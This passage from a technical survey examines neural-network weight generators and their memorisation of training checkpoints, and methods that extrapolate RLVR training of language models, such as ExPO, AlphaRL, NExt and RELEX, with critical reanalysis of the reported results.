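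Further measurements support this. The average distance from generated p-diff networks to training checkpoints was 6.3, compared with 6.9 between two training checkpoints, as expected if the generated networks are nearer the centre. In a repeat on ImageNet, 84.4% of the generated weight values fell within one standard deviation of the training mean, compared with 68.7% of the training values.

### Possible causes of copying

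The first version of the study, from June 2025, reported that the usual remedies for copying in image generators did not work. Zeng and colleagues tried shorter training, larger and smaller generators, and several ways to keep a generator from fitting its examples too closely. Some changes increased the distance between the generated networks and the training networks, but only by making the generated networks worse. For example, a version of G.pt with fewer layers produced networks at a normal distance of 3.70, but their accuracy fell from 94.0% to 86.6%.

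The CVPR 2026 version is less pessimistic. It suggests three possible causes: too little data, generators that are too large, and too little use of the structure of weights.

The evidence on the effect of more training data comes mainly from G.pt. Zeng and colleagues increased its training collection from 2.1 million checkpoints to 20.4 million and applied a statistical test for copying. The test ranks generated and held-out networks by their distance to the nearest training network. A score near zero means the two groups are mixed evenly, and a strongly negative score means the generated networks are closer to the training networks than the held-out ones are, which suggests copying. G.pt's score rose from −8.5 to 3.5, so the copying disappeared. The generated networks were then slightly farther from the training collection than the held-out networks were, which can be a sign that a generator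 fits its data too loosely.

Generating weights therefore does not have to mean copying them, but avoiding copying took 20.4 million checkpoints. At 200 checkpoints per run, collecting that many would take about 102,000 training runs, all for a tiny digit classifier. More data did not help Hyper-Representations, whose score stayed at −13.6 when its collection grew from 2,896 checkpoints to 24,136.

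HyperDiffusion provides the best evidence that a generator's size affects memorisation. It has 1.4 billion weights, while all its training networks together contain 101 million, so it had room to store every example individually. Zeng and colleagues retrained it on networks with purely random weights, which have no pattern to learn. The generated networks were still only 0.8 from the nearest training example on average, although the examples were 16.0 from one another.

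The same argument is less convincing for G.pt. Zeng and colleagues compare its 378 million weights with 81 million values in the training data, but the 81 million counts only the last checkpoint of each run. G.pt trained on all 200 checkpoints from each run, which contain about 16 billion values, or 43 times as many as G.pt has weights. Checkpoints from one run repeat much of the same information, so the effective amount of training data is somewhere between 81 million and 16 billion values.

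The third possible cause is that generators treat weights as plain lists of numbers. Hyper-Representations is supposed to learn permutation symmetry from reordered examples. But when Zeng and colleagues reordered the neurons of a trained network, the autoencoder restored a network whose accuracy differed by 6 percentage points on average, compared with a difference of 12.7 points between two unrelated training networks.

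Adding examples with reordered neurons to HyperDiffusion's training data worsened its results, and with a single extra ordering it no longer produced recognisable shapes. Its training networks all start from the weights of the first one, which keeps their neurons in roughly the same order. The added examples probably did harm by removing this consistency.

Zeng and colleagues also trained an ordinary image generator on 2,749 photographs of flowers, the same number of examples used to train HyperDiffusion. The image generator produced new flowers, but when trained on 100 or 500 photographs, it often copied them. This suggests that weights are harder to learn from than pictures, although the two generators also differed in size, design and training.

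### DeepWeightFlow

*DeepWeightFlow* (Gupta, Biggs and colleagues, 2026) responded directly to this criticism. Its generator usually learns from 100 networks that started from different random weights, using only the final checkpoint of each. It generates every weight in the network, and the generated networks need no further training.

DeepWeightFlow handles permutation symmetry before any weights reach the generator. It picks one trained network as a reference and uses Git Re-Basin to reorder the neurons of the others to match it. Git Re-Basin looks for the order that gives the largest dot product between the two networks' lists of weights. Networks A and B from the earlier example have weights (1, −1, 1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1, 1), with the incoming weights first, so their dot product is 0. Swapping B's neurons makes the lists identical and raises the dot product to 4. In a deeper network, the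 best order for one layer depends on the order of the next, so the method reorders one layer at a time and goes through the network repeatedly. Transformers need a related method that also matches attention heads.

The generator then uses flow matching. During its training, it takes a list of random numbers x₀ and a trained network's weights x₁ and draws a straight line between them:

x(t) = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁

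The generator takes a point on this line and the time t as input, and learns to predict the velocity x₁ − x₀. If a weight starts at −0.20 and should end at 0.16, the halfway point is −0.02 and the velocity is 0.36. Many such lines cross, so the generator learns the average velocity at each point. To produce a network, it starts from new random numbers and follows the predicted velocities from t = 0 to t = 1.

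Gupta and colleagues compared DeepWeightFlow with two other generators of complete ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10. The accuracies come from separate studies that used different training networks.

| Generator | Training networks | Generated networks |
|---|---|---|
| SANE (2024) | 92.14% | 68.6% |
| RPG (2025) | 95.3% | 95.1% |
| DeepWeightFlow | 94.45% | 93.55% |

DeepWeightFlow also generated BERT language models with 118 million weights, which predict the ratings of Yelp reviews. Their predictions correlated with the real ratings about as well as those of the networks it was trained on (0.791 against 0.790). Training the generator takes around ten minutes for most networks, and producing a new network takes seconds. Generated networks with batch normalisation work well only after a pass through the original training data to recalculate some averages.

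The benefit of aligning neurons depended on the size of the generator. The table shows results for a small vision transformer, where the networks used to train the generator had 83.3% accuracy.

| Width of the generator's hidden layers | With alignment | Without alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 384 | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| 256 | 83.1% | 82.5% |
| 128 | 69.1% | 41.2% |
| 64 | 43.1% | 12.7% |

Alignment made a large difference to the small generators and almost none to the large ones. Gupta and colleagues favour the explanation that a large generator can learn the more complicated distribution. Another possible explanation is that a large generator has room to store 100 networks individually, in which case the order of their neurons hardly matters.

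### How new are DeepWeightFlow's networks?

For its larger networks, DeepWeightFlow first compresses the weights with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the main directions in which the training networks differ and describes each network by its position along them. The 100 training networks can differ from their average in at most 99 independent directions, and any network generated from these directions is a weighted average of the training networks, in which some coefficients may be negative.

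A blend can still behave in a new way, but the results without alignment make that doubtful for ResNet-18. Blending networks whose neurons are in different orders usually ruins them, as averaging A and B did. The largest generator still reached 93.47% when trained on unaligned networks, almost the same as with alignment. Most likely, each generated network consists almost entirely of one training network.

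Gupta and colleagues used p-diff's measure of shared mistakes to test diversity on MNIST classifiers, which are small enough to generate without PCA. The generated networks made different mistakes from the training networks while keeping their accuracy. However, they overlapped in accuracy and similarity with training networks with moderate added noise. By Zeng and colleagues' standard, the generated networks are no better than the noise baseline.

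Gupta and colleagues answer that the generated networks also differ from the noisy ones when compared directly, so they cannot be the same networks with noise added. But two copies of one network with different random noise would also differ from each other. A better control would measure how much two such copies differ and check whether the generated networks differ from the noisy ones by more.

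The generated networks are useful for transfer to other tasks, but no more useful than the 100 training networks, so anyone who has those could use one of them instead. After one epoch of training on STL-10, another set of photographs, generated ResNet-18 networks reached 79.7% accuracy and the training networks 79.8%, while networks with random starting weights reached 38.3%.

### RPG and the case for weight generation

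RPG is the strongest other generator of complete networks. It cuts each layer into chunks of equal length and labels each chunk with its position. A recurrent network processes the chunks in sequence to capture how they relate across layers, and a diffusion model generates their values. According to Zhangyang Wang and colleagues, RPG generates image classifiers with up to about 200 million weights, more than 2,000 times as many as the largest complete network from p-diff. The accuracy of its version of a large ImageNet classifier is within a few tenths of a percentage point of that from ordinary training. The memorisation study did not include RPG, and this accuracy does not rule out memorisation, because a copy of a training network would be just as accurate.

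Zhangyang Wang and colleagues discuss RPG in their May 2026 position paper, *Weight Space Should Be a First-Class Generative AI Modality*. They argue that researchers should treat trained networks as a type of data, like images or text. The model-sharing site Hugging Face alone hosts over a million public checkpoints. Good networks also share a lot of structure. Low-loss paths often connect separately trained networks, and training tends to move the weights in a few directions. Wang and colleagues argue that if weights follow patterns, it is wasteful to rediscover those patterns by training from scratch for every task.

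The proposed generator would sample weights to suit a description of the architecture, the task or user, and the training method. According to the paper, this is most practical for small additions to large models, such as LoRA weights. The paper's largest example is HY-WU, which has 8.11 billion weights and generates 0.72 billion LoRA weights for an 80-billion-weight model. That is about 11 generator weights for each weight produced, compared with 47,500 for G.pt on MNIST.

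Zhangyang Wang and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They accept the memorisation findings and warn that a generator may learn only a compressed description of its collection. Most generated networks only match networks from well-tuned training, and generating weights for architectures outside the collection remains an open problem. A low-loss path between two good networks does not give a generator a way to find other good ones. Generators may also reproduce proprietary weights or pass on hidden backdoors from the networks they were trained on.

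Their answer to the sceptics is that weight generation could be worthwhile if it replaced the many small training runs that adapt a model to each user or task, even if it didn't replace the training of large models. This argument is reasonable, and novelty in the memorisation study's sense matters less for it, because a generator that makes a useful adapter for a new user has done something that copying could not.

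Some of the paper's evidence is weaker than it appears because the paper misdescribes G.pt. Each G.pt model handled a single task, and none of the tasks involved language, but the paper describes one model trained on both image and language tasks whose interpolations mix the two.

### What a convincing test of novelty would require

A good test needs networks from many independent runs, with some runs kept out of the generator's training data. The held-out networks show how far apart two separately trained networks normally are and how many mistakes they share. A generated network should resemble them on both measures and perform equally well. *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation* (2026) comes close to this test. It scores each network on task performance, similarity of behaviour and similarity of weights, then checks whether the generated networks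 have the same mix of scores as independently trained ones. Its generator has permutation symmetry built in, so it does not need to align the neurons first.

A copy of a training network can look new if its neurons have been reordered, so the test has to line up the neurons before measuring distance. Rescaling the neurons can also move a copy far from the original in weight space. Blends of several training networks are harder to detect than copies. If many training networks are all a distance d apart, their average is about 0.71d from each of them, so a generator that only averages can produce a network about 71% as far from the training networks as they are from each other.

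For this reason the test also needs simple competitors: the nearest training network, noisy copies, and averages of networks with aligned neurons. Zhangyang Wang and colleagues propose a similar list and would call a generator novel only if it performs better than these at a comparable distance. The result for p-diff depended on the competitor, since it beat noisy copies but only tied with averaging.

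A more practical test would use an ensemble, a group of networks that vote on each answer. One could start with an ensemble of all the training networks, add ten generated ones, and compare the gain in accuracy with the gain from adding ten newly trained networks. Ensembles work because their members make different mistakes, so copies and close blends of the training networks would add almost nothing. If the generated networks helped as much as the new ones, they would be worth having as long as generating them took less compute than ten training runs.

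## Extrapolating the reinforcement learning of language models

The generators in the previous section need a large collection of finished networks to learn from. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a language model is trained on problems whose answers a program can check. For this kind of training, a few early checkpoints from a single run may be enough to predict the later weights, and the predictor can be a straight line.

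### How RLVR works

The most common RLVR algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model writes several answers to each problem, and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. To score each answer, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two answers out of eight are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets a score of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The optimiser makes the tokens of right answers more likely and those of wrong answers less likely, in proportion to these scores.

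Every token in an answer gets the same score, so a correct step is penalised if the answer later goes wrong. This makes the gradients very noisy. RLVR is also slow, because the model has to generate all the answers it trains on. A typical step in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* uses 128 problems with 16 answers each, or 2,048 answers of up to 16,000 tokens. A full run takes about 2,000 GPU-hours.

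### Nearly straight paths

In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, which first appeared in January 2026, Tianle Wang and colleagues fitted a straight line to each weight's values over a whole training run. They measured the fit with R², the share of a weight's variation that the line accounts for. In 12 runs, the median R² was between 0.73 and 0.87. The runs covered three RL algorithms and Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights.

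An R² of 0.7 is less impressive than it sounds, because even a weight that moves up or down at random at each step, with no trend, has an average R² of about 0.44. This happens because a random walk usually ends up some distance from where it started. The R² of the RLVR weights is still clearly higher. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate written answers, had a median R² of only 0.43, but that run is a poor control because it used a different model and a learning rate 1,000 times the usual RLVR rate.

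The model's outputs also changed steadily. Tianle Wang and colleagues tracked the log-probability of each token in a fixed set of answers, and the median R² was again above 0.7 in every run. Words such as "wait" and "but", which often introduce a correction, became steadily more likely.

They attribute the straightness to noise in the training signal. The noise obscures rare patterns, so the model mostly learns frequent ones, which push the weights in the same direction throughout training. Adding artificial noise to supervised fine-tuning raised its median R² from 0.43 to 0.58, still well below that of the RLVR runs. They also prove that the GRPO gradient keeps roughly the same direction if the weights stay close enough to their starting values. But the gradient's length is proportional to √(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers. As p rises from 0.2 to 0.8, this factor grows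 from 0.5 to 2, so the proof explains why the weights move in a constant direction better than it explains why they move at a constant speed.

### Extrapolation from two checkpoints

The simplest way to use this regularity is the two-checkpoint rule from the first section, which adds β times the change between two checkpoints to the earlier one. When the rule was applied to the starting model and the step 300 checkpoint, accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose as the target step increased, peaked near step 900 (β = 3), and then fell. Tianle Wang and colleagues recommend tuning β on a validation set for each task.

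They also applied the rule to logits, the scores that a language model converts into token probabilities. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the probability of one rises from 20% to 30% between two checkpoints. Doubling the change in the logits raises its probability to 42%. This method averaged 46.7% on four benchmarks, compared with 44.8% for ordinary RL, probably because it avoided some of the damage that can occur late in a run. It doesn't produce new weights, though, so both checkpoints have to run for every token.

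Tianle Wang and colleagues avoided long jumps by alternating real training with short extrapolations, much as the Weight Nowcaster Network does. With cycles of 20 real steps and 100 extrapolated ones, the model passed 38% on AIME 2024 after 180 real steps. Ordinary training took 1,100 steps, which gives their headline speedup of 6.1 times. With cycles of 100 real and 100 extrapolated steps, the speedup in reaching 40% was only 1.6 times.

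A higher learning rate would also move the weights further per step. Tianle Wang and colleagues report that raising it tenfold cut accuracy from 42% to 32%. But a tenfold increase is a crude test, and a rate two or three times higher would be a stronger baseline.

Extrapolation can also improve training without skipping any steps. *RISE* (Li, Yavuz and Joty, 2026) extrapolates the latest stretch of RLVR a little further and uses the resulting model as a teacher. The model being trained then learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token, which gives much more detailed feedback than one reward per answer. This beat ordinary RLVR on mathematics, science, coding and multi-step agent tasks, but took 1.3 to 1.6 times as long.

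### ExPO and AlphaRL

Extrapolation had already worked in another kind of training. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, studied models trained to give answers that people prefer. Their method, ExPO, takes a model's weights before this training (θ₀) and after it (θ₁), then moves further in the same direction:

θ₂ = θ₁ + α ( θ₁ − θ₀ )

This is the two-checkpoint rule with β = 1 + α. ExPO assumes only that moving the weights a little further along the line will keep improving the model, and does not try to forecast any particular future checkpoint. Zheng and colleagues chose α by scoring the resulting models' answers with a separate reward model.

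In one experiment, a model trained on 20% of the preference data won 12.9% of comparisons against GPT-4, after a correction for answer length. ExPO raised this to 21.3%, above the 17.3% for the model trained on all the data. Applying ExPO to a model trained on 40% of the data gave only 16.6%, so longer training did not always give a better direction for extrapolation. ExPO also amplifies unwanted behaviors. For example, it raised one 20-billion-weight model's win rate by 10.1 points, but only by 2.4 after the length correction, so much of the gain probably came from longer answers.

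Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, developed a method for RLVR called AlphaRL. They first found that a small part of each weight matrix's change accounts for most of the improvement. They kept only the strongest rank-1 component of each change and scaled it up to the size of the full change. Adding this to the starting model recovered about 99% of the trained model's reasoning accuracy on average. Rank here refers to the matrix of changes, as in LoRA, not to the path the weights take over time.

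AlphaRL extracts this layer at each early checkpoint and fits a linear relationship between its values and the checkpoint's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. It then solves for the values that correspond to the target accuracy. On Qwen3-8B-Base, a run stopped 40% of the way through training averaged 46.3% on six benchmarks. AlphaRL raised this to 53.3%, compared with 53.4% for the full run. With two other RL algorithms, AlphaRL ended about two points below the full run.

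Cai and colleagues found similar results on GLM and Llama models. In a simple poker game, AlphaRL raised the win rate at 40% of training from 43% to 59%, compared with 65% after full training. However, the method uses test accuracy to choose the weights, and MATH-500 is also one of the benchmarks in the results. The target is a relative accuracy of 1, which means matching the fully trained model, but anyone using the method on a new run would not yet know that model's score.

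### NExt and the case against a straight line

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) dispute the claim that weights change linearly during reinforcement learning in *Low-Rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*. They fitted a line to each parameter's values at the first ten checkpoints and used it to predict the next five. For more than half of the parameters, R² was below zero, meaning the forecast was worse than a constant equal to the average of the five future values.

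A forecast can have a negative R² even when the trend is real. If a weight's next values are 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 and the forecast is 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5, the slope is exactly right but R² is −12.5. So a weight's path can look straight over a whole run and still be hard to forecast over a short stretch.

Chen and colleagues' method, NExt, trains the language model with LoRA for 150 steps, saving a checkpoint every ten. A small neural network then learns to predict the rank-1 part of each matrix's change over the next 50 steps from the change since the start of training and the change since the previous checkpoint. NExt multiplies the predicted change by 1.5, adds it to the weights and trains for another 100 steps. Chen and colleagues compare these 250 real steps with 400 steps of GRPO. The table shows average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks.

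| Model (Qwen2.5) | GRPO, 250 steps | GRPO, 400 steps | AlphaRL, 250 | Linear extrapolation, 250 | NExt, 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 18.9% | 21.1% | 19.7% | 18.7% | 21.6% |
| 3B | 29.5% | 30.7% | 28.4% | 29.6% | 31.0% |
| 7B | 23.1% | 24.0% | 21.6% | 22.7% | 24.2% |
| 14B | 26.3% | 27.7% | 25.0% | 26.2% | 28.3% |

NExt did slightly better than the longer GRPO runs and cut the time for the 3B model from 18.7 hours to 11.7. Linear extrapolation did no better than ordinary training with the same number of steps, which conflicts with Tianle Wang and colleagues' results.

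It is unclear whether NExt does better because its predictor is nonlinear, since it also uses LoRA, while the linear methods in the table train all the weights. Chen and colleagues tried removing LoRA or either of the predictor's two inputs, and each change made the results worse. But they didn't test a version that replaced the predictor with a straight line and kept everything else the same.

### RELEX, step by step

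Wei and colleagues keep the straight line but apply it to a single number per weight matrix. Their method, RELEX, works as follows:

1. Train for a short while and save a checkpoint at every step.
2. For each weight matrix, subtract the starting weights from each checkpoint. Write each change as one long row and stack the rows into a table.
3. Find the one direction that best fits all the rows, using singular value decomposition.
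4. Measure how far each checkpoint has moved along that direction.
5. Fit a line to those distances, extend it to the target step, and add the resulting movement to the starting weights.

For example, suppose a matrix has only two weights, and their changes after one, two and three steps are (3.4, 3.8), (7.4, 6.8) and (12.6, 8.2). The best direction is (0.8, 0.6), and the distances along it are 5, 10 and 15. The first distance is 3.4 × 0.8 + 3.8 × 0.6 = 5, and the others are calculated the same way. A line through these distances reaches 50 at step 10, so RELEX predicts a change of 50 × (0.8, 0.6) = (40, 30). Fitting a separate line to each weight would predict (44.6, 23.9), because it also extrapolates the fluctuations perpendicular to the best direction.

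RELEX applies the rank-1 approximation to each matrix's path over time, not to the matrix itself, so it discards less of each checkpoint's structure than AlphaRL does. The method takes little computation, because 75 checkpoints require only a 75 by 75 table of dot products for each matrix. Storage is a bigger burden, since 100 checkpoints of an 8-billion-weight model take up about 1.6 terabytes at two bytes per weight.

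Wei and colleagues trained three Qwen models for 500 steps with GRPO on MATH, a collection of competition problems. RELEX used the first 75 steps for the two smaller models and the first 100 for the largest to predict the rest.

| MATH accuracy | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 48.2% | 64.0% | 73.9% |
| Full RLVR, 500 steps | 71.5% | 85.5% | 88.5% |
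| RELEX | 71.6% | 85.6% | 87.4% |
| Two-checkpoint rule | 70.4% | 82.8% | 87.2% |
| ExPO | 67.7% | 82.7% | 85.5% |
| AlphaRL | 67.3% | 80.7% | 85.0% |
| Share of training steps used | 15% | 15% | 20% |

On average across MATH and five other mathematics benchmarks, RELEX scored 1.6 points higher than full training on the 1.5B model, 0.7 higher on the 4B and 0.9 lower on the 8B.

Much of the improvement comes early in training, before RELEX has to predict anything. Its forecast for step 100 of the 1.5B run, only 25 steps past the observed ones, scored 67.8%, which is 84% of the improvement from the starting model to the fully trained one. RELEX supplies most of the rest, which took ordinary training another 400 steps.

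### Would a more complex predictor do better?

Wei and colleagues changed one part of RELEX at a time on the 1.5B model, again observing 75 steps.

| Version | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RELEX | 67.8% | 70.0% | 70.1% | 70.9% | 71.6% |
| Separate line for each weight | 67.4% | 68.5% | 69.8% | 70.4% | 70.7% |
| Five directions | 67.0% | 68.4% | 69.9% | 69.8% | 70.6% |
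| Cubic curve | 66.9% | 17.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Neural forecaster | 67.2% | 69.5% | 70.5% | 70.5% | 72.1% |

The neural forecaster was slightly better than the line at steps 300 and 500 and slightly worse at the other three. Averaged over all five steps, the two were almost equal. The cubic curve collapsed because its highest-order term soon dominates outside the observed range, the same problem the parabola had in the first section.

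These results count against NExt's argument for a nonlinear predictor, though they come from only one model. The differences among the other versions are small, and even on 5,000 test problems, a score near 70% has a standard error of about 0.6 points.

### How Wei and colleagues chose the window and the target

The number of observed steps makes little difference at step 500 but a large difference at later steps. The table shows MATH accuracy for each window.

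| Steps observed | 1.5B, step 500 | 1.5B, step 1,000 | 4B, step 500 | 4B, step 1,000 | 8B, step 500 | 8B, step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70.8% | 66.3% | 84.1% | 78.3% | 84.7% | 22.7% |
| 75 | 71.6% | 68.4% | 85.6% | 73.6% | 87.0% | 50.4% |
| 100 | 70.4% | 71.2% | 85.0% | 61.3% | 87.7% | 82.4% |
| 125 | 70.9% | 71.6% | 83.7% | 50.9% | 87.5% | 85.6% |

When extrapolated from 50 observed steps to step 1,000, the 8B model scored 22.7%, down from 73.9% before any RLVR. The paper's abstract gives extrapolation from 50 steps to 1,000 as an example of "continued improvement", but all three models extrapolated from 50 steps scored lower at step 1,000 than at step 500. Observing more steps raised the step-1,000 scores of the 1.5B and 8B models but lowered the 4B model's.

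The main results use the windows with the best test scores at step 500, which are 75 steps for the smaller models and 100 for the largest. This favours RELEX, because someone using it on a new model would not know which window to choose. Averaged over all four windows, RELEX still does well, with scores of 70.9%, 84.6% and 86.7%, but it no longer matches full training, falling short by 0.6, 0.9 and 1.8 points.

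Choosing the target step poses a similar problem. Wei and colleagues trained each model until its accuracy levelled off, at 500 steps, and used that length in the main comparison. In practice the user would have to guess the length or test several forecasts on validation problems. Testing forecasts takes much less compute than training, but the final score has to be measured on problems not used for validation. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), which introduces another RLVR method, gives an idea of how much selection can matter. Choosing each run's best checkpoint instead of the one at a fixed step raised average scores by 1.7 to 2.0 points.

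### Matching accuracy with the wrong weights

RELEX's predicted weights are far from the real ones. On the 1.5B model with 75 observed steps, Wei and colleagues compared the predicted change from the starting model with the true change. The cosine similarity between the two fell from 0.72 at step 100 to 0.35 at step 500, an angle of about 70 degrees, while the predicted change grew from 1.26 to 2.70 times the size of the true one. Yet the predicted model was as accurate as the real one at step 500.

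Multiplying 2.70 by 0.35 gives about 0.95, so the forecast moves almost the right distance in the true direction. But it also moves about 2.5 times that distance at right angles to the true direction, so by these average figures the starting model is closer to the real final weights than RELEX's forecast is.

Wei and colleagues attribute RELEX's success to removing noise by keeping the steady direction and discarding the erratic ones. This may explain why one direction works better than five, but not why a direction 70 degrees from the true one works at all.

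Suppose instead that the weights followed a random walk, with every training step moving them the same distance in a new random direction. After n steps, they would typically be √n step lengths from the start, because random steps partly cancel. Between steps 75 and 500, the true change would grow by a factor of √(500/75), or 2.58. A straight extension of the first 75 steps would grow by a factor of 500/75, or 6.67, and end up 2.58 times too long. Its cosine with the true change would be 1/2.58, or 0.39. This length ratio and cosine are already close to the measured 2.70 and 0.35. The right-hand column below gives the values calculated for RELEX's own fit to a random walk in a very large number of dimensions.

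| | Measured on the 1.5B model | Random walk with no trend |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine at step 100 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Cosine at step 500 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Relative size at step 100 | 1.26 | 1.17 |
| Relative size at step 500 | 2.70 | 2.47 |
| Strongest direction's share of the top five | 81% | 84% |
| R² of the line along that direction | above 0.98 for most matrices | 0.96 |

Wei and colleagues use the measurements in the last two rows as evidence that RLVR follows a simple, predictable path, but a random walk with no trend looks almost as simple by the same measures. The accuracy of the forecasts is better evidence of predictability, since a model would not learn mathematics from steps in purely random directions.

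The most likely explanation is that training combines a small, steady drift that improves the model with a much larger amount of noise. Extending the early path by a factor of 6.67 makes the drift about the right length for step 500. It also magnifies the noise from the first 75 steps, which moves the forecast far from the real weights. If that noise has little effect on the model's answers, the forecast can match the trained model's accuracy despite having different weights.

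This would also explain many of the failures. Noise grows with the square root of the number of steps in real training, but in proportion to the distance in a straight-line forecast, so it eventually becomes large enough to damage the model. A longer window reduces the problem, as it did for the 1.5B and 8B models. The 4B model doesn't fit this explanation, because its long-range forecasts got worse with longer windows. Perhaps its drift slows down or changes direction.

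The individual weights that Tianle Wang and colleagues measured followed straighter paths than a random walk would, so the movement of RLVR weights may not be mostly random in every run. Their runs may have been long enough for the drift to stand out, since drift grows faster than noise.

On this account, RELEX predicts an improvement that many different sets of weights could produce, and the real run reaches one of them. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) gives this some support. It finds that models trained by different groups from the same starting model tend to improve on the same problems. The median correlation between two models' gains was 0.50 for one starting model and 0.33 for another.

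One could test the explanation by repeating the 1.5B run with the training problems in a different order. If the explanation is right, the two final models should be about equally accurate but share little of their noise, and RELEX's forecast from the first run should agree with the second run only along the shared drift. To test whether such noise is harmless, one could add random changes as large as the forecast's sideways error to a real final model.

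### Abilities outside mathematics

A model can match the full run in mathematics and still do worse on other tasks. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, tested the kind of approximation AlphaRL uses, in which each matrix keeps only the strongest component of its change. On four models trained only with RLVR, scores on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice safety questions, fell by 3.8 to 4.5 points. General knowledge scores also fell on all four, and instruction-following scores fell on three.

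Enlarging the remaining layer may explain the harm to the model's other abilities better than losing the discarded parts of the change, which Ye and colleagues conclude preserve those abilities. One 7B model scored 78.3% on SafetyBench before RLVR, 77.4% after it and 73.2% with the rank-1 change. If discarding parts of the change were the only cause of the drop, discarding all of it should lower the score further, but that restores the original model and its 78.3%. The enlarged layer must therefore do some damage itself.

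RELEX uses a different approximation, so these losses may not apply to it, but Wei and colleagues tested it only on mathematics. NExt was tested more broadly, and it performed about as well as 400 steps of GRPO on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 subject areas. NExt trains for 100 real steps after its jump, which may repair some damage.

### Is RLVR a special case?

RLVR may be easy to extrapolate because it changes the weights little. Cai and colleagues compared how much each of several training methods changed the weights. They also measured how much of the trained model's MATH-500 accuracy remained with only the enlarged rank-1 layer.

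| Training method | Average size of change | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 0.01 | 100% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 0.79 | 62% |
| Distillation on the model's own answers | 1.46 | 56% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10.75 | 2.5% |
| Distillation on a teacher's answers | 21.24 | 1.5% |

The larger the change, the less accuracy the model keeps. Cai and colleagues take this as evidence that RLVR's improvement is concentrated in one direction, while fine-tuning needs many. But the starting models can already solve many of these problems, so a model that keeps only 2.5% of the accuracy has lost abilities it had before training. Forcing a large change into a single direction may destroy the model. The table is therefore better evidence that small changes can be distorted without much harm than that RLVR has a uniquely simple structure.

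A related idea is that RLVR mostly brings out abilities the model already has. Tianle Wang and colleagues argue that a straight path supports this, because later training strengthens a direction set early on instead of finding new ones. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) looked for such abilities in the starting models' answers. It examined problems that a model solved more reliably after RL and identified 26 decisive steps in the solutions. The starting model had already used 25 of these steps correctly in a right answer and stated the remaining step in a wrong answer. But the study chose problems that the starting model already solved in one to four of eight attempts, so most of the steps were almost certain to appear in its correct answers.

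Another common argument for this view comes from giving both models many attempts at each problem. If the starting model catches up with the RL model after enough attempts, RL has probably not added new abilities. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) found that this evidence is often weaker than it looks. In two well-known comparisons, the starting model appeared to overtake the RL model after 27 and 56 attempts, but neither result was statistically significant. Changing the maximum answer length could also reverse which model was ahead.

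Extrapolation shows that the direction of improvement appears early in training, but this does not settle the debate, because a new ability could also develop steadily along a fixed direction. The window may be long enough for that learning to have begun.

*The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides evidence from models that control robots using camera images and written instructions. For the robot model π0.5, keeping only the four strongest components of each matrix's change in one group of modules preserved most of the gain from RL. On CALVIN, a robot benchmark, the starting model succeeded 61.8% of the time, compared with 87.0% with the full change to those modules and 86.7% with only the four components. Applying only the remaining components reduced success to 48.7%, so the weaker parts of an RL change are not always harmless. The experiment compressed a change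 after training had finished, so it did not test whether the change could be predicted from earlier checkpoints.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have tested RELEX itself outside mathematics, or on a model from another family, or with an algorithm other than GRPO. The poker experiment with AlphaRL is the closest thing to a forecast on a very different task. Coding problems would be a good next test because programs can check the answers, but the problems need different skills from mathematics. Such a test should fix the window and target step in advance and include benchmarks unrelated to the training task.

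## How predictable ordinary training is when measured directly

RLVR changes an already trained model only slightly, which may be why its path can be extended in a straight line. Ordinary training starts from random weights and changes them much more. A common argument is that ordinary training is still predictable because its path through millions of dimensions stays close to a subspace with only a few.

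### Evidence for low-dimensional training

The loss curves steeply in a few directions of weight space and is almost flat in the rest. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, found that the gradient soon lies almost entirely in the space spanned by the steep directions. For an image classifier, the number of these directions is about the number of classes, so about ten for MNIST or CIFAR-10. Individual directions could rotate quickly, but the ten-dimensional space they spanned changed little over hundreds of steps. If learning happened only in that space, a forecaster would need to predict ten numbers instead of millions.

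A large gradient does not guarantee lasting movement, though. For example, the loss 50x² − 0.2y is a valley with steep walls along x and a gentle slope along y. At x = 0.02 the slopes are 2 and −0.2, so 99% of the squared gradient lies along x. With a learning rate of 0.02, x jumps back and forth between 0.02 and −0.02. After 100 steps x is back where it started, while y, with only 1% of the squared gradient, has advanced by 0.4.

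Something similar may happen in real networks. Fanqi Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 paper in which Song, Ahn and Yun question whether a network can learn when confined to such a subspace.

In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023), Mao, Griniasty and colleagues studied networks' predictions instead of their weights. They trained networks with 2,296 combinations of architecture, optimiser, settings and random start on CIFAR-10 and saved about 150,000 checkpoints. For each checkpoint, they recorded the probabilities the network gave the ten classes on all 50,000 training images. Three dimensions captured 76% of the structure of the distances between checkpoints, and 50 dimensions captured 98%. On ImageNet, three dimensions captured 84%. Larger networks followed much the same path as smaller ones of similar design, but faster.

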